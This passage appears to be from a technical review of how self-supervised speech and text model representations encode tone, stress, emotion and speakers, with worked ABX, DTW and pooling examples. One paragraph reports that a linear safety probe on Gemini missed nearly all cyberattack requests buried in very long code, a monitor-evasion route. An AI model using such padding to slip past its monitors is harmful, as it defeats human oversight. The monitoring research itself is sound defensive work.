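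In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) studied wav2vec 2.0 models trained on four languages. They found that the directions that distinguish tones are mostly at right angles to those that distinguish phones or speakers. Sharing directions with vowels therefore does not explain why tone disappears, but these angles don't measure how far apart the tones lie. In nearly all cases, linear probes were also less accurate for tones than for phones, even though there were far fewer tones to choose from. Tone may thus be harder to read even before clustering, so its small share of the variance may not explain all of the loss.

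An experiment that varied the clustering data supports the variance explanation more directly. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, raised the pitch of one word in an English sentence by 15% and counted how many of its units changed. With 2,000 clusters on HuBERT's tenth layer, 9.4% changed if the clusters came from neutral speech and 11.0% if they came from emotional speech. The explanation predicts this increase because pitch varies more in emotional speech. But the increase is small, and the units also became more sensitive to the speaker.

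The score of 0.57 for k-means on vowel averages is harder to interpret, because the probe also changed from an LSTM to a logistic regression and averaging can remove a pitch contour. But in the 2024 study, averaging and switching probes without clustering lowered the Mandarin model's tone score only from 0.79 to 0.76. Most of the drop to 0.57 probably comes from describing a whole vowel with a single unit instead of the usual five to ten.

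### Emotion, emphasis and speaker identity

Neither study by Osakuade and King tests the units in an application. Sanders, Li and colleagues did so for expressive English in *Segmentation-Variant Codebooks for Preservation of Paralinguistic and Prosodic Information* (2025). They trained a network to turn HuBERT vectors or units back into audio, then had a classifier identify the speaking style. The classifier was right 74.7% of the time for audio made from the original vectors, but 24.5% for audio made from units with 500 clusters and 31.6% with 2,000. A speech recogniser's word error rate changed much less, rising from 13.4% to 20.7% with 500 clusters and 18.6% with 2,000. Probes for emphasised words showed a similar loss to the style classifier, with F1 falling from 0.704 to 0.115 with 500 clusters.

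A probe identified emotion with 50.7% accuracy when Sanders and colleagues averaged each utterance's vectors before clustering, compared with 28.3% when they clustered first. Speech sounds change many times during an utterance, while an emotion often lasts throughout, so averaging reduces the phonetic variation that dominates single frames. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper found in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) that the direction of greatest variance among utterance averages mainly reflects pitch and the speaker's gender. Pitch can therefore be prominent in the geometry of utterance averages even if tone is not prominent in the geometry of single frames.

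After clustering, a probe can still identify speakers fairly well if it can use a whole utterance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, counted how often each HuBERT unit occurred and used only these counts to identify one of 20 Mandarin speakers. With units from the ninth layer, accuracy was 75.2% for 500 clusters and 88.5% for 1,000, compared with 5% for guessing. *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022) also reports that speakers become easier to identify as the number of clusters grows. Each unit may carry little information about the speaker, but the probe can combine hundreds of them from an utterance, whereas it has to identify a tone from the few units of one vowel.

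Units made without k-means can do even better. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes a system that represents speech by selecting word pieces. Counts of the selected pieces predicted emotion with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for averaged hidden states from the speech model Whisper. These counts also cover a whole recording.

Developers can also train the network and the cluster centres together so that the units keep more prosody. Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Tokenizer*, trained them to recognise words and to reconstruct the audio. Emotion recognition from the units rose from 41.7% to 51.7%, while the word error rate on clear speech rose only from 4.3% to 4.6%.

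Language models trained on the two kinds of unit gave the opposite result. In a test of whether a model prefers recordings in which the sentiment stays the same throughout, the model trained on ordinary k-means units scored 80.5% and the one trained on the new units scored 67.5%. On the same test for speaker identity, they scored 86.0% and 66.0%. Onda and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it shows that a classifier's score on the units doesn't reliably predict what a language model will learn from them.

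Still, probing the units is a quick check before training a language model, and for a tone language it should include tone. If the probe identifies tone poorly, developers can add clusters, use a layered method or replace hard assignment with soft assignment, which records how strongly a frame belongs to several clusters. *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* (2026) reports that soft assignment captured linguistic and prosodic information more accurately than ordinary units in voice conversion, where a system re-creates speech in another person's voice.

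## Comparing utterances by distance: the ABX test on stress, pitch accent and tone

Reducing Mandarin speech to 500 k-means units loses much of its tone information, yet distances between the original frame vectors can separate Mandarin tones very well. In ABX tests by Sun and colleagues, the best speech model had a tone error rate of 5%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the strongest models was a larger version of the Mandarin HuBERT that Osakuade and King had clustered. K-means and ABX both use unmodified distances, but they compare very different sets of recordings.

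### Triplets that differ only in prosody

In Sun and colleagues' main example, A is the noun "subject", with stress on the first syllable, and B is the verb "subject", with stress on the second. One speaker says both. X is the noun said by a different speaker, so it should lie closer to A than to B.

In *fastabx* terms, this test is "on" prosody, "by" phonemes and "across" speaker. An "across" attribute is the same in A and B but different in X, so the change of voice adds to both distances and favors neither answer. If A and X shared a speaker and B did not, a representation could pass the test by encoding only the speaker's voice.

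Both words in each pair are real, so speakers produce both patterns naturally when they read the words in sentences. Sun and colleagues cut the words out of the recordings before passing them to the models. Without this step, the frame vectors would also reflect the rest of the sentence, which differed between the English nouns and verbs.

### Alignment and scoring

Dynamic time warping (DTW) can align A and X even if they have different numbers of frames. Suppose each frame is a single number for pitch. A falls (5, 4, 1), X falls more slowly (5, 5, 3, 1) and B rises (1, 4, 5). The distance $d(i,j)$ between frame $i$ of one recording and frame $j$ of the other is the difference between their numbers. The alignment begins with the two first frames and ends with the two last ones, and every step moves forward by one frame in either recording or in both. The lowest total cost of reaching a pair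 of frames, written $T(i,j)$, is the cheapest total among the pairs that lead to it plus the distance between the two frames themselves:

$$T(i,j) = \min\{T(i-1,j-1),\; T(i-1,j),\; T(i,j-1)\} + d(i,j)$$

Filling in this formula from the top left gives the following totals for A and X, with the cheapest path in bold.

| | X: 5 | X: 5 | X: 3 | X: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 5** | **0** | **0** | 2 | 6 |
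| **A: 4** | 1 | 1 | **1** | 4 |
| **A: 1** | 5 | 5 | 3 | **1** |

The frames 4 and 3, for instance, differ by 1. The smallest total among the three cells that lead to this pair is 0, so the new total is 1. The bottom right cell contains the total distance for the whole alignment, which is also 1. The same calculation for B and X gives 10.

Sun and colleagues divide each total by the number of cells on the path, here four, so the distances are 0.25 and 2.5 and the triplet passes. The division matters when paths differ in length. A total of 12 over 30 cells, or 0.4 per cell, is a better match than a total of 10 over 20 cells, or 0.5 per cell.

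Real frames are vectors of several hundred numbers, so the calculation needs a distance between vectors. *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) uses either the angle between frame vectors or the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions, and averages it along the path.

DTW reduces the effect of duration, which is one of the cues to English stress. In the grid, X holds its high pitch for an extra frame without adding to the distance. Some information about duration survives because the frame vectors themselves reflect it. Cassini, Hain and Ragni (2025), in *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations*, compared 3,732 pairs of neutral and emphasised words, matched for speaker and sentence. They averaged the frame vectors of each word, which removes the number of frames, and subtracted the neutral average from the emphasised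 one. This difference predicted the increase in duration better than either average alone.

A triplet scores 1 if A is closer to X, 0 if B is closer and 0.5 if the distances are equal. Sun and colleagues average first over pairs of speakers within each contrast and then over contrasts, so words with more recordings don't get more weight. They subtract the result from 1 to get an error rate.

### Seventeen speech models and native listeners

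For English, ten speakers recorded 15 noun-verb pairs such as "permit". For Japanese, ten speakers recorded 23 pairs that differ in pitch accent, such as "ame", which means "rain" or "candy" depending on its pitch pattern. The Mandarin recordings came from an existing collection of single syllables spoken by six actors. Pairing each of the four tones with every other tone for 385 syllables gave 2,310 contrasts.

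Sun and colleagues tested every layer of 17 self-supervised speech models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT trained on English, Japanese, Mandarin or many languages at once. They reported each model's best layer. They also played triplets to 33 native speakers of American English, 18 of Japanese and 15 of Mandarin, who chose whether A or B sounded more like X.

| Contrast | Native listeners' error | Models' error |
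|---|---|---|
| English stress | 29% | 26% for the worst model |
| Japanese pitch accent | 9% | 19% for the best model |
| Mandarin tone | 2% | 5% for the best model |

On all three contrasts, the models did far better than chance and better than two standard descriptions of the sound spectrum, mel spectrograms and MFCCs. Earlier probe studies had shown that speech models encode prosody. These results show that prosody also affects the distances enough to decide most comparisons between minimal pairs, even in models trained without prosodic labels.

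The models' lead over English listeners is weaker evidence. It rests on 15 pairs of words, and each model was scored at its best layer, chosen on the same recordings. In four of the pairs, an unstressed vowel also weakens, as in the first syllable of the verb "project", so a representation that encoded only vowel quality could distinguish some of those pairs. Models and listeners both did best on such words, which contributes to the very strong correlation (0.94) between their error rates across the English words. Still, the correlation means that pairs that confuse listeners also tend to lie close together in the representations.

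In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small nonlinear probe on the same English recordings to predict which syllable was stressed. Its F1 score on new speakers was 0.865 for HuBERT and 0.88 for wav2vec 2.0. If those scores correspond to an accuracy of about 87.5%, the earlier model with two normally distributed classes predicts an ABX error of about 21% even when A, B and X vary only along the direction that separates the classes. The worst of Sun and colleagues' models had an error of 26%, so nuisance variation seems to add little error in these triplets.

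That estimate is rough. Tanibata and colleagues trained their own copies of the two networks, and their probe used the average of each word's frames instead of an alignment. They also trained and tested it on the same 15 word pairs, so it could learn cues specific to those words.

### Words heard in their sentences

Cutting words out of sentences removes cues that listeners normally use. For example, the Japanese words for "bridge" and "edge", both "hashi", differ mainly in the pitch of the particle that follows them. To measure the effect of context, Sun and colleagues passed whole Japanese sentences through the models and kept only the frames of the target word. The error at the best layer fell by a median of 9.4 percentage points across models, with larger improvements in deeper layers.

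A word's frames can contain information about its surroundings because transformers combine information across the whole recording. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) proposes that each frame represents the previous, current and next speech sound along separate sets of directions.

The gain may be smaller in ordinary speech. Sun and colleagues ran this comparison only on Japanese, where both members of a pair came from sentences with otherwise identical wording. Context could therefore add information about pitch without adding differences in the neighbouring words. In a search through real recordings, the neighbouring words would also differ, which would increase the distances.

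### Why tone survives ABX but not clustering

The Mandarin triplets hold the syllable constant in the same way. When A, B and X are all "ma", the large differences between speech sounds mostly cancel, and tone can determine whether A or B is closer to X even if it affects the vectors only slightly. In contrast, k-means groups frames from every syllable at once, and most of its clusters reflect the larger differences.

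Suppose that a change of syllable adds 100 to the squared distance between two recordings and a change of tone adds 4. If X is "ma" with a high tone, A is "ma" with a high tone and B is "ma" with a dipping tone, then A is closer to X by 4. If A is instead "li" with a high tone, B is closer by 96, even though it has the wrong tone. ABX on minimal pairs excludes such comparisons between different syllables, while k-means depends on them throughout.

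Tests on phonemes show how much such control matters. In *MauBERT*, Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues (2025) measured how well HuBERT distinguishes phonemes in five languages it had not been trained on. The error was 3.77% when A, B and X had the same neighbouring sounds and the same speaker. It rose to 8.55% when the neighbouring sounds could vary, but only to 4.92% when they were held constant and X came from a different speaker. The tone test holds the syllable constant, so relaxing that condition would probably have a much larger effect.

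Other differences between the two tone studies may also contribute. Sun and colleagues used isolated syllables from six actors, while Osakuade and King used connected speech from 400 people. ABX also combines the evidence from all the frames of a syllable, while k-means assigns each frame separately. Neither study ran both tests on the same recordings, so it is unclear how much each factor matters.

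Sun and colleagues recommend their test for choosing a model and layer before clustering. The test may help rank the candidates, but a low error does not mean that k-means will preserve tone. According to *fastabx*, earlier studies found that ABX scores strongly predict how coherently a language model trained on clustered units will generate speech. But those scores measured differences between phonemes, which are among those that clustering preserves best.

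A more direct check is to replace every frame with its cluster centre and run the prosodic test again. The *fastabx* library accepts discrete representations, so this needs no new method. If clustering turns the high and the dipping "ma" into the same sequence of units, their distances to X are equal and the triplet scores 0.5. The increase in error over the original frames would measure how much clustering loses on the contrasts that matter to listeners.

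### Speakers and speech sounds in separate directions

Differences between speakers remain in these triplets even when the phonemes match. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) tested what happens when these differences are removed too. They averaged the frame vectors for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 speech sounds, then used PCA to find the main directions along which the speaker averages vary and those along which the sound averages vary. In the CPC-big model, the 20 main speaker directions had an average similarity of only 0.13 to the closest phonetic direction, where 0 means a right angle.

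Right angles let a linear probe ignore the speaker, but they do not keep the speaker out of the distances. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the part of a frame vector that reflects the speech sound and $\mathbf{s}$ the part that reflects the speaker, and the two lie at right angles, then

$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}'\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}'\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{s}'\rVert^2$$

plus the contribution of anything else that varies. Liu and colleagues removed the second term by deleting the part of every vector that lay along the speaker directions. They then repeated their probes and an ABX test on phonemes in which X came from a different speaker.

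| Model | Speaker probe error | Phone probe error | ABX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big, original | 0.45% | 25.18% | 4.11% |
| CPC-big, speaker directions removed | 82.30% | 25.37% | 3.77% |
| CPC-small, original | 10.21% | 36.47% | 8.10% |
| CPC-small, speaker directions removed | 84.69% | 37.20% | 6.73% |

After the change, the phone probe did slightly worse in both models, but distances reflected the speech sound better. The probe had already learned to ignore the speaker, so the change did not help it. The probe results alone would have given no reason to make the change.

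The improvement for CPC-big is modest because speaker differences were already fairly small. Liu and colleagues also averaged the vectors for every combination of speaker and sound. Of the 13 directions in which these averages varied most, ten matched only phonetic directions and one matched only a speaker direction. Removing speaker differences therefore leaves phonetic variation, which is the largest source of variation and matters most for tone.

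Mohamed and colleagues found the same near-right angles between speaker and phonetic directions in six trained models. Phone probes were more accurate on layers where these angles were closer to 90 degrees, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five transformer models. Probe accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the averages of the different speech sounds were spread over the available directions. Mohamed and colleagues did not test whether either measure also predicts ABX error.

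### Sound, meaning and the course of training

Other distance tests compare whole words. Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, measured the cosine similarity of pairs of spoken words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", and of near-synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every layer of every model they compared, the similar-sounding words were closer together. Near-synonyms were still closer than random pairs, so meaning also affects the distances, but much less than sound does.

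Choi and colleagues also found that passing whole utterances through HuBERT, instead of single words, made the cosine similarities of all word pairs high and nearly equal. Earlier studies had extracted word information from such vectors, so Choi and colleagues stressed that "the existence of information is not equivalent to how representations are distanced". Sun and colleagues could still get better ABX results in context, because ABX depends only on which of two distances is smaller. Its results can improve even when all distances shrink.

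High accuracy on a task that seems to require meaning may not show that the representation contains much information about meaning. Speech models do very well at recognising the intent of spoken commands, such as changing the language of a device. On one popular set of commands, Choi and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with a decision tree that used only counts of each word in a command, with no information about what the words mean.

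de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, followed nine kinds of linguistic information through the training of six models on 831 hours of Dutch. Similarity to the acoustic signal rose first and levelled off after about 10,000 training steps. Grammatical structure came last. The models began to outperform a network trained on non-speech sounds at about 25,000 steps for parts of speech and 50,000 for relations between words.

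De Heer Kloots and colleagues' ABX test used Dutch homophones, such as the singular "brigade" and plural "brigaden", which have the same phonetic transcription. During training, the representations sometimes distinguished homophones before reaching their best scores for word form. They point out that people may pronounce homophones slightly differently, so the homophone scores may partly reflect sound instead of meaning.

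For speech sounds, syllables and words, they measured how well the vectors formed clusters, but only after projecting the vectors onto the directions that best separated the labelled categories. This score uses distances, but it is closer to a probe than to ABX because the labels determine the directions. The order in which properties appear during training may therefore depend partly on which test was used for each.

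### The choice of layer, words and distance

Sun and colleagues report error rates for the best layer of each model, but anyone using a model has to choose a layer in advance. They found that choosing it using synthetic recordings raised the median error on natural speech by only 0.04 percentage points for Japanese and 0.07 for Mandarin. For English, the increase was 0.47 or 0.76 points, depending on the speech synthesiser.

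Synthetic speech was less reliable for choosing between models. Model rankings on natural and synthetic recordings agreed well for Japanese, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but only moderately for Mandarin, at 0.52. For English, one synthesiser gave a correlation of 0.61 and the other 0.35, which could be due to chance. The middle half of the English error rates spans only 1.7 points, so a few words could reverse the order of two models.

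ABX scores also depend on the metric used to measure the distance between frames. Choi and colleagues chose cosine similarity because the models' training objectives use it, whereas other studies may use Euclidean distance. The software matters too. During the development of *fastabx*, a widely used earlier program was found to have always cut off the last frame of each item. A vowel may last only a few frames, so such an error can affect comparisons between published scores.

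### Comparing dialects and correcting pronunciation

Dialect researchers use DTW distances directly, without ABX's third recording. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024) compares Italian dialects by aligning recordings of the same words from different places, dividing each distance by length and averaging over the words. *Quantifying Language Variation Acoustically with Few Resources* (2022) applies DTW to hidden states of wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned on labelled speech, because such models had come closest to listeners' judgements.

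These distances can match human perception well. In *Neural Representations for Modeling Variation in Speech* (2020), distances from a wav2vec 2.0 model accounted for 76% of the variation in listeners' judgments of how native-like different speakers' English sounded. Distances based on phonetic transcriptions accounted for 60%, and adding them to the model's distances raised the figure only from 76% to 77%.

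Comparing the same word in two dialects removes differences in vocabulary, but the distance still combines differences in vowels, consonants, prosody and speakers' voices. If vowels and consonants dominate the distance, two dialects with similar vowels but different word melodies may seem closer than listeners would judge them. Removing speaker directions, as Liu and colleagues did, could reduce the effect of individual voices. To measure prosodic differences separately, researchers would need words whose vowels and consonants match across the dialects.

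Language-learning software can make a more controlled comparison because the learner's intended word is known. The software could compare a learner's "subject" with native recordings of both the noun and the verb. A mispronounced vowel would add to both distances, so the difference between them would still mainly reflect stress. A single distance to the correct recording could not separate vowel errors from stress errors. The software could also use the alignment to show the learner where in the word the distances diverge.

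Sun and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it on learners. On Japanese words cut out of their sentences, even the best model was wrong in about one comparison in five, so a learner would often receive a false correction. Keeping the surrounding sentence should help. Averaging the distances to several native speakers should also help, because it reduces the effect of any one voice. Learners' accents would still add variation that the tests on native speakers did not include.

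## What averaging over tokens or frames removes

DTW compares two recordings frame by frame and in order, which a search engine cannot do if it stores only one averaged vector per recording. Suppose each frame is a single number for pitch, and the pitch rises in one recording (1, 2, 3) and falls in another (3, 2, 1). Both have a mean of 2, so no probe or distance that uses only the mean can tell them apart.

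The two pitch contours are identical after averaging, so rescaling cannot separate them. In the earlier thousand-dimensional example, the vectors still contained the class difference, so scaling up the right direction could make it show in the distances.

The data-processing inequality states the general rule. Let $Y$ be the property, $H$ the full set of token or frame vectors, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ their mean. Then

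$$I(Y;\boldsymbol{\mu}) \le I(Y;H)$$

where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If rising and falling pitch are equally common, the frames reveal 1 bit about the direction and the mean reveals 0. The same inequality holds for anything else calculated from $H$ alone. But it only sets a limit. When the mean reveals as much about the property as the full set of vectors, the two sides are equal and averaging costs nothing.

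### Frames that already contain their context

Information about order can survive averaging if the network has encoded it in each frame. Suppose every frame vector contains the pitch and the change in pitch since the previous frame, with the change set to 0 for the first frame. The rising recording becomes (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 0.67). The falling one becomes (3, 0), (2, −1), (1, −1), with a mean of (2, −0.67). A linear probe can separate the two means using the second number.

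*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single hidden state in a language model already contains information about the preceding tokens, in compressed form.

Some of the earlier speech results fit this. Mandarin tone depends largely on how pitch moves, yet averaging each vowel's frames barely lowered Osakuade and King's score for it. Tanibata and colleagues' stress probe also did well on averaged frames. Neither result proves that information about frame order survived averaging, because tones also differ in average pitch, and stress changes the frames of the stressed syllable.

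In *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026) tested averaged vectors on tasks that depend on intonation. They trained small networks to compress a recording's pitch and loudness curves into one vector, and compared the results with mean-pooled vectors from WavLM, a self-supervised speech model that processes the full audio. One dataset had 358 recordings of 19 English speakers saying nine sentences with three intonation contours, such as a rise-fall-rise. Another had 1,440 recordings of 24 speakers saying two sentences with eight emotions.

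A small nonlinear classifier had to recognise the contour or emotion in two tests, one with new speakers and one with new speakers saying new sentences. On emotion, WavLM and another model that processes the full audio did best in both tests. On contours, the best competing models had a smaller lead over the pitch-and-loudness vectors.

In the third test, the training data never included the tested sentence with the correct class. For example, if the test recording was "dogs are sitting by the door" spoken angrily, the training data contained that sentence only with other emotions. The models that process the full audio did very poorly on emotion and fell below chance on contours.

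If averaging had removed the relevant information, these models should have done badly in the first two tests too. The classifier probably relied on the words instead. On a third dataset, with 16 sentences spoken by 19 synthetic voices, a logistic regression on the mean-pooled WavLM vectors identified the sentence with 100% accuracy and the voice with 72%. For one of the pitch-and-loudness networks, accuracy was 41% for the sentence and 40% for the voice. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a classifier can rely on a strong feature and neglect a weaker one that is also present.

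Losing detail can be useful. Meza and colleagues compared how well their own networks told questions from statements, and those that averaged over time did best in the third test. They suggest that averaging discarded fine timing patterns tied to particular sentences.

### One strong token among a hundred

Averaging can also weaken a property that doesn't depend on token order. Suppose a probe gives each token a score, and the scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Every text has 100 tokens, and in half the texts one token's score is raised by 4. If we knew which token to check, a threshold of 2 on its score would classify 97.7% of the texts correctly.

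Averaging all 100 scores reduces the difference between the two kinds of text to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.1. The best threshold is then right $\Phi(0.04/0.2)$, or 58%, of the time. In general, if $m$ of $n$ tokens are shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\,\delta}{2\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

With one token shifted by 4, this gives 74% for texts of 10 tokens and 52.5% for texts of 1,000. When irrelevant dimensions dilute a class difference, a probe can give them zero weight. Here the noise from the other tokens lies along the same direction the probe uses, so changing the weights cannot remove it after averaging.

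Using the largest token score instead of the average raises accuracy from 58% to about 87%. Suppose we label a text positive if any token score exceeds 3. An ordinary token stays below 3 with probability 0.99865, so an ordinary text of 100 tokens is correctly labeled negative 87.4% of the time. A text with a shifted token is correctly labeled positive 86.1% of the time.

The maximum also becomes less reliable as texts get longer, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 tokens, 74% of ordinary texts would have at least one score above 3. Raising the threshold to 3.6 brings the accuracy to about 78%, still far better than averaging the scores.

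The mean is better when the evidence is spread across many tokens. If all 100 tokens are shifted by 0.4, the average is right 97.7% of the time, while the maximum is right about 69% of the time, even with its best threshold. Averaging helped Sanders and colleagues identify emotion for the same reason.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a similar pattern in text. They trained probes on hidden states of the language model Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, and tested them on six datasets unlike the training data. Probes that averaged over all tokens, with equal or learned weights, did best overall. Learned weights helped only slightly, and the plain mean did best with few training examples. Probes that took the maximum over tokens came close only on medical material,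 where particular words may have determined the label.

For a linear probe, averaging the vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ and averaging the raw scores are the same operation:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i + b\right)$$

Scoring every token separately with a linear probe and then averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average of the token vectors. This does not hold for nonlinear probes, or if each score is turned into a probability before averaging. For example, raw scores of 6 and −2 average 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of their two probabilities is 0.56.

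In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used this kind of linear probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set its weights and threshold without any long inputs. The probe missed 13.69% of attacks shorter than 10,000 tokens, but 99.13% of harmful requests placed before, after or within very large amounts of code.

A threshold set too high for long inputs may have caused some of these misses. But the token vectors still contained the evidence, since a probe with learned token weights missed only 1.34% after training on long inputs.

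### Maximum, attention and covariance pooling

The maximum is one of several alternatives to the mean. Attention pooling is a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens themselves:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $\mathbf{q}$ so that informative tokens get more weight. For single pitch values with $q = 1$, the different summaries give these results:

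| Summary | Rising (1, 2, 3) | Falling (3, 2, 1) | Level (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2 |
| Variance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average change between frames | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The maximum, attention and variance separate the level contour from the rising and falling ones, but only the summary in the last row separates rising from falling. The first four summaries ignore the order of the vectors, so they can reflect order only if the network has already encoded it in the vectors.

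Attention can also dilute a token's contribution. If $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 5 for one token and 0 for all others, that token gets 60% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.015% in a text of a million. Taking the maximum in each dimension separately can instead produce a combination of values that no token has. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (1, 1).

Covariance pooling records which features occur together in the same token. Suppose one dimension indicates that a word concerns a phone's screen and another that the word is critical. One review has the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its criticism concerns the screen. Another has (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its criticism concerns something else. Both reviews have the mean (0.5, 0.5), but the average product of the two dimensions is 0.5 in the first review and 0 in the second.

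A hidden state has far too many pairs of dimensions to use them all, so Sarfati and colleagues first reduce each token vector to $k$ numbers in two different ways, using learned matrices $L$ and $R$. They then average the products:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L^\top\mathbf{x}_i\right)\left(R^\top\mathbf{x}_i\right)^\top$$

The result is a table of $k \times k$ numbers, which is the input to a linear classifier. The classifier was trained to predict whether a language model's answer to a forecasting question would turn out to be correct. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with 11,835 training answers and 2,960 test answers, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790 and the mean-pooled probe 0.768. The two probes used different layers, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. On GLM-4.5-Air, the selected probe used attention and had an AUROC of 0.783.

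More flexible pooling can also do worse than the mean. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replaced each token's hidden states with their angles to the hidden states of 600 reference texts, and trained probes on these angles to predict whether a separate safety classifier would label a response unsafe. They tested six language models on two datasets, each with 600 training prompts. Attention pooling consistently had a lower AUROC than mean pooling, with large gaps on both datasets.

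If $\mathbf{q}$ is zero, all tokens get equal weight and attention pooling becomes the mean. The attention probe could therefore have matched the mean-pooled one, but training did not find such weights. Giving the rarer class more weight in training helped substantially, but the attention probe still did worse overall. On one dataset, the gap was largest for long responses. When Bakker and Louizos used ordinary hidden states instead of angles, attention and the mean did about equally well, so the problem came from combining attention with these features.

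### How often texts end up with similar means

These examples show what averaging can remove, but not how much it removes from real text. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured one kind of loss by looking for pairs of texts whose token vectors have similar means but different spreads. They scale each text's vectors so that the mean has length 1. Let $d_\mu$ be a quarter of the squared distance between the two means, and $d_\Sigma$ a similarly scaled distance between the two covariance matrices. The collapse score is

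$$(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the means are close and the spreads differ. The level and rising contours would score 0.04. The rising and falling contours have the same mean and variance, so they would score 0, even though averaging removes the whole difference between them. A low score therefore does not rule out that averaging has removed information about order.

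Hara and colleagues compared all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They tested four pretrained models and eight existing text encoders derived from those models by contrastive training.

| Pretrained model | Score | Scores after contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
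| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Seven of the eight encoders scored lower than the model they came from. Hara and colleagues attribute this to token vectors within a text moving closer together. If all tokens in a text have nearly the same vector, the mean is close to each of them and averaging removes little spread. Contrastive training may encourage this because its loss depends only on the averaged vector, so information helps lower the loss only if it affects the average.

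This supports the claim that averaging removes little from these encoders' output, at least in terms of the spread of their final token vectors. But earlier layers may have already removed details of the text when they made the tokens so similar. Hara and colleagues also found that models with lower collapse scores did better on the MTEB benchmark, with a rank correlation of −0.678 across the twelve models. Some of this correlation may be because the four pretrained models were not trained to compare texts.

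Texts that cover several subjects are harder to summarise in one vector. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive how far an average lies from its parts. For $k$ sentence vectors of length 1, let $D$ be the average cosine distance between two of them, where cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The average cosine distance between a sentence and the mean of all $k$ is then

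$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,D}$$

For ten sentences with $D = 0.4$, this distance is 0.2, so a query that exactly matches one sentence has an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to the whole text. If the ten sentence vectors are all at right angles to each other, the similarity is only 0.32.

Real encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging sentence vectors, so the formula is only an approximation. Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the diversity of the sentences and their average distance from the vector of the joined text.

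They then tested whether length or variety harms retrieval more. They replaced each sentence in a collection with a longer text, made either by repeating the sentence up to ten times or by adding other sentences. For 1,000 query sentences, they checked whether the nearest neighbour was still the text made from the same sentence. It nearly always was after repetition, but only about 70% of the time after they added one other sentence, and less often after they added more.

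Some of that drop comes from the test itself, which counts a retrieved text as wrong if it contains the query sentence but was built around another one. The repetition result is clearer, and shows that making a text longer without adding new content barely changes its nearest neighbours.

### Matching token by token

A search system can avoid pooling altogether by storing every token's vector. Late interaction, a method of comparing texts token by token, finds the most similar token in the second text for each token in the first and adds up the similarities:

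$$s(a,p) = \sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos\left(\mathbf{h}^a_i,\mathbf{h}^p_j\right)$$

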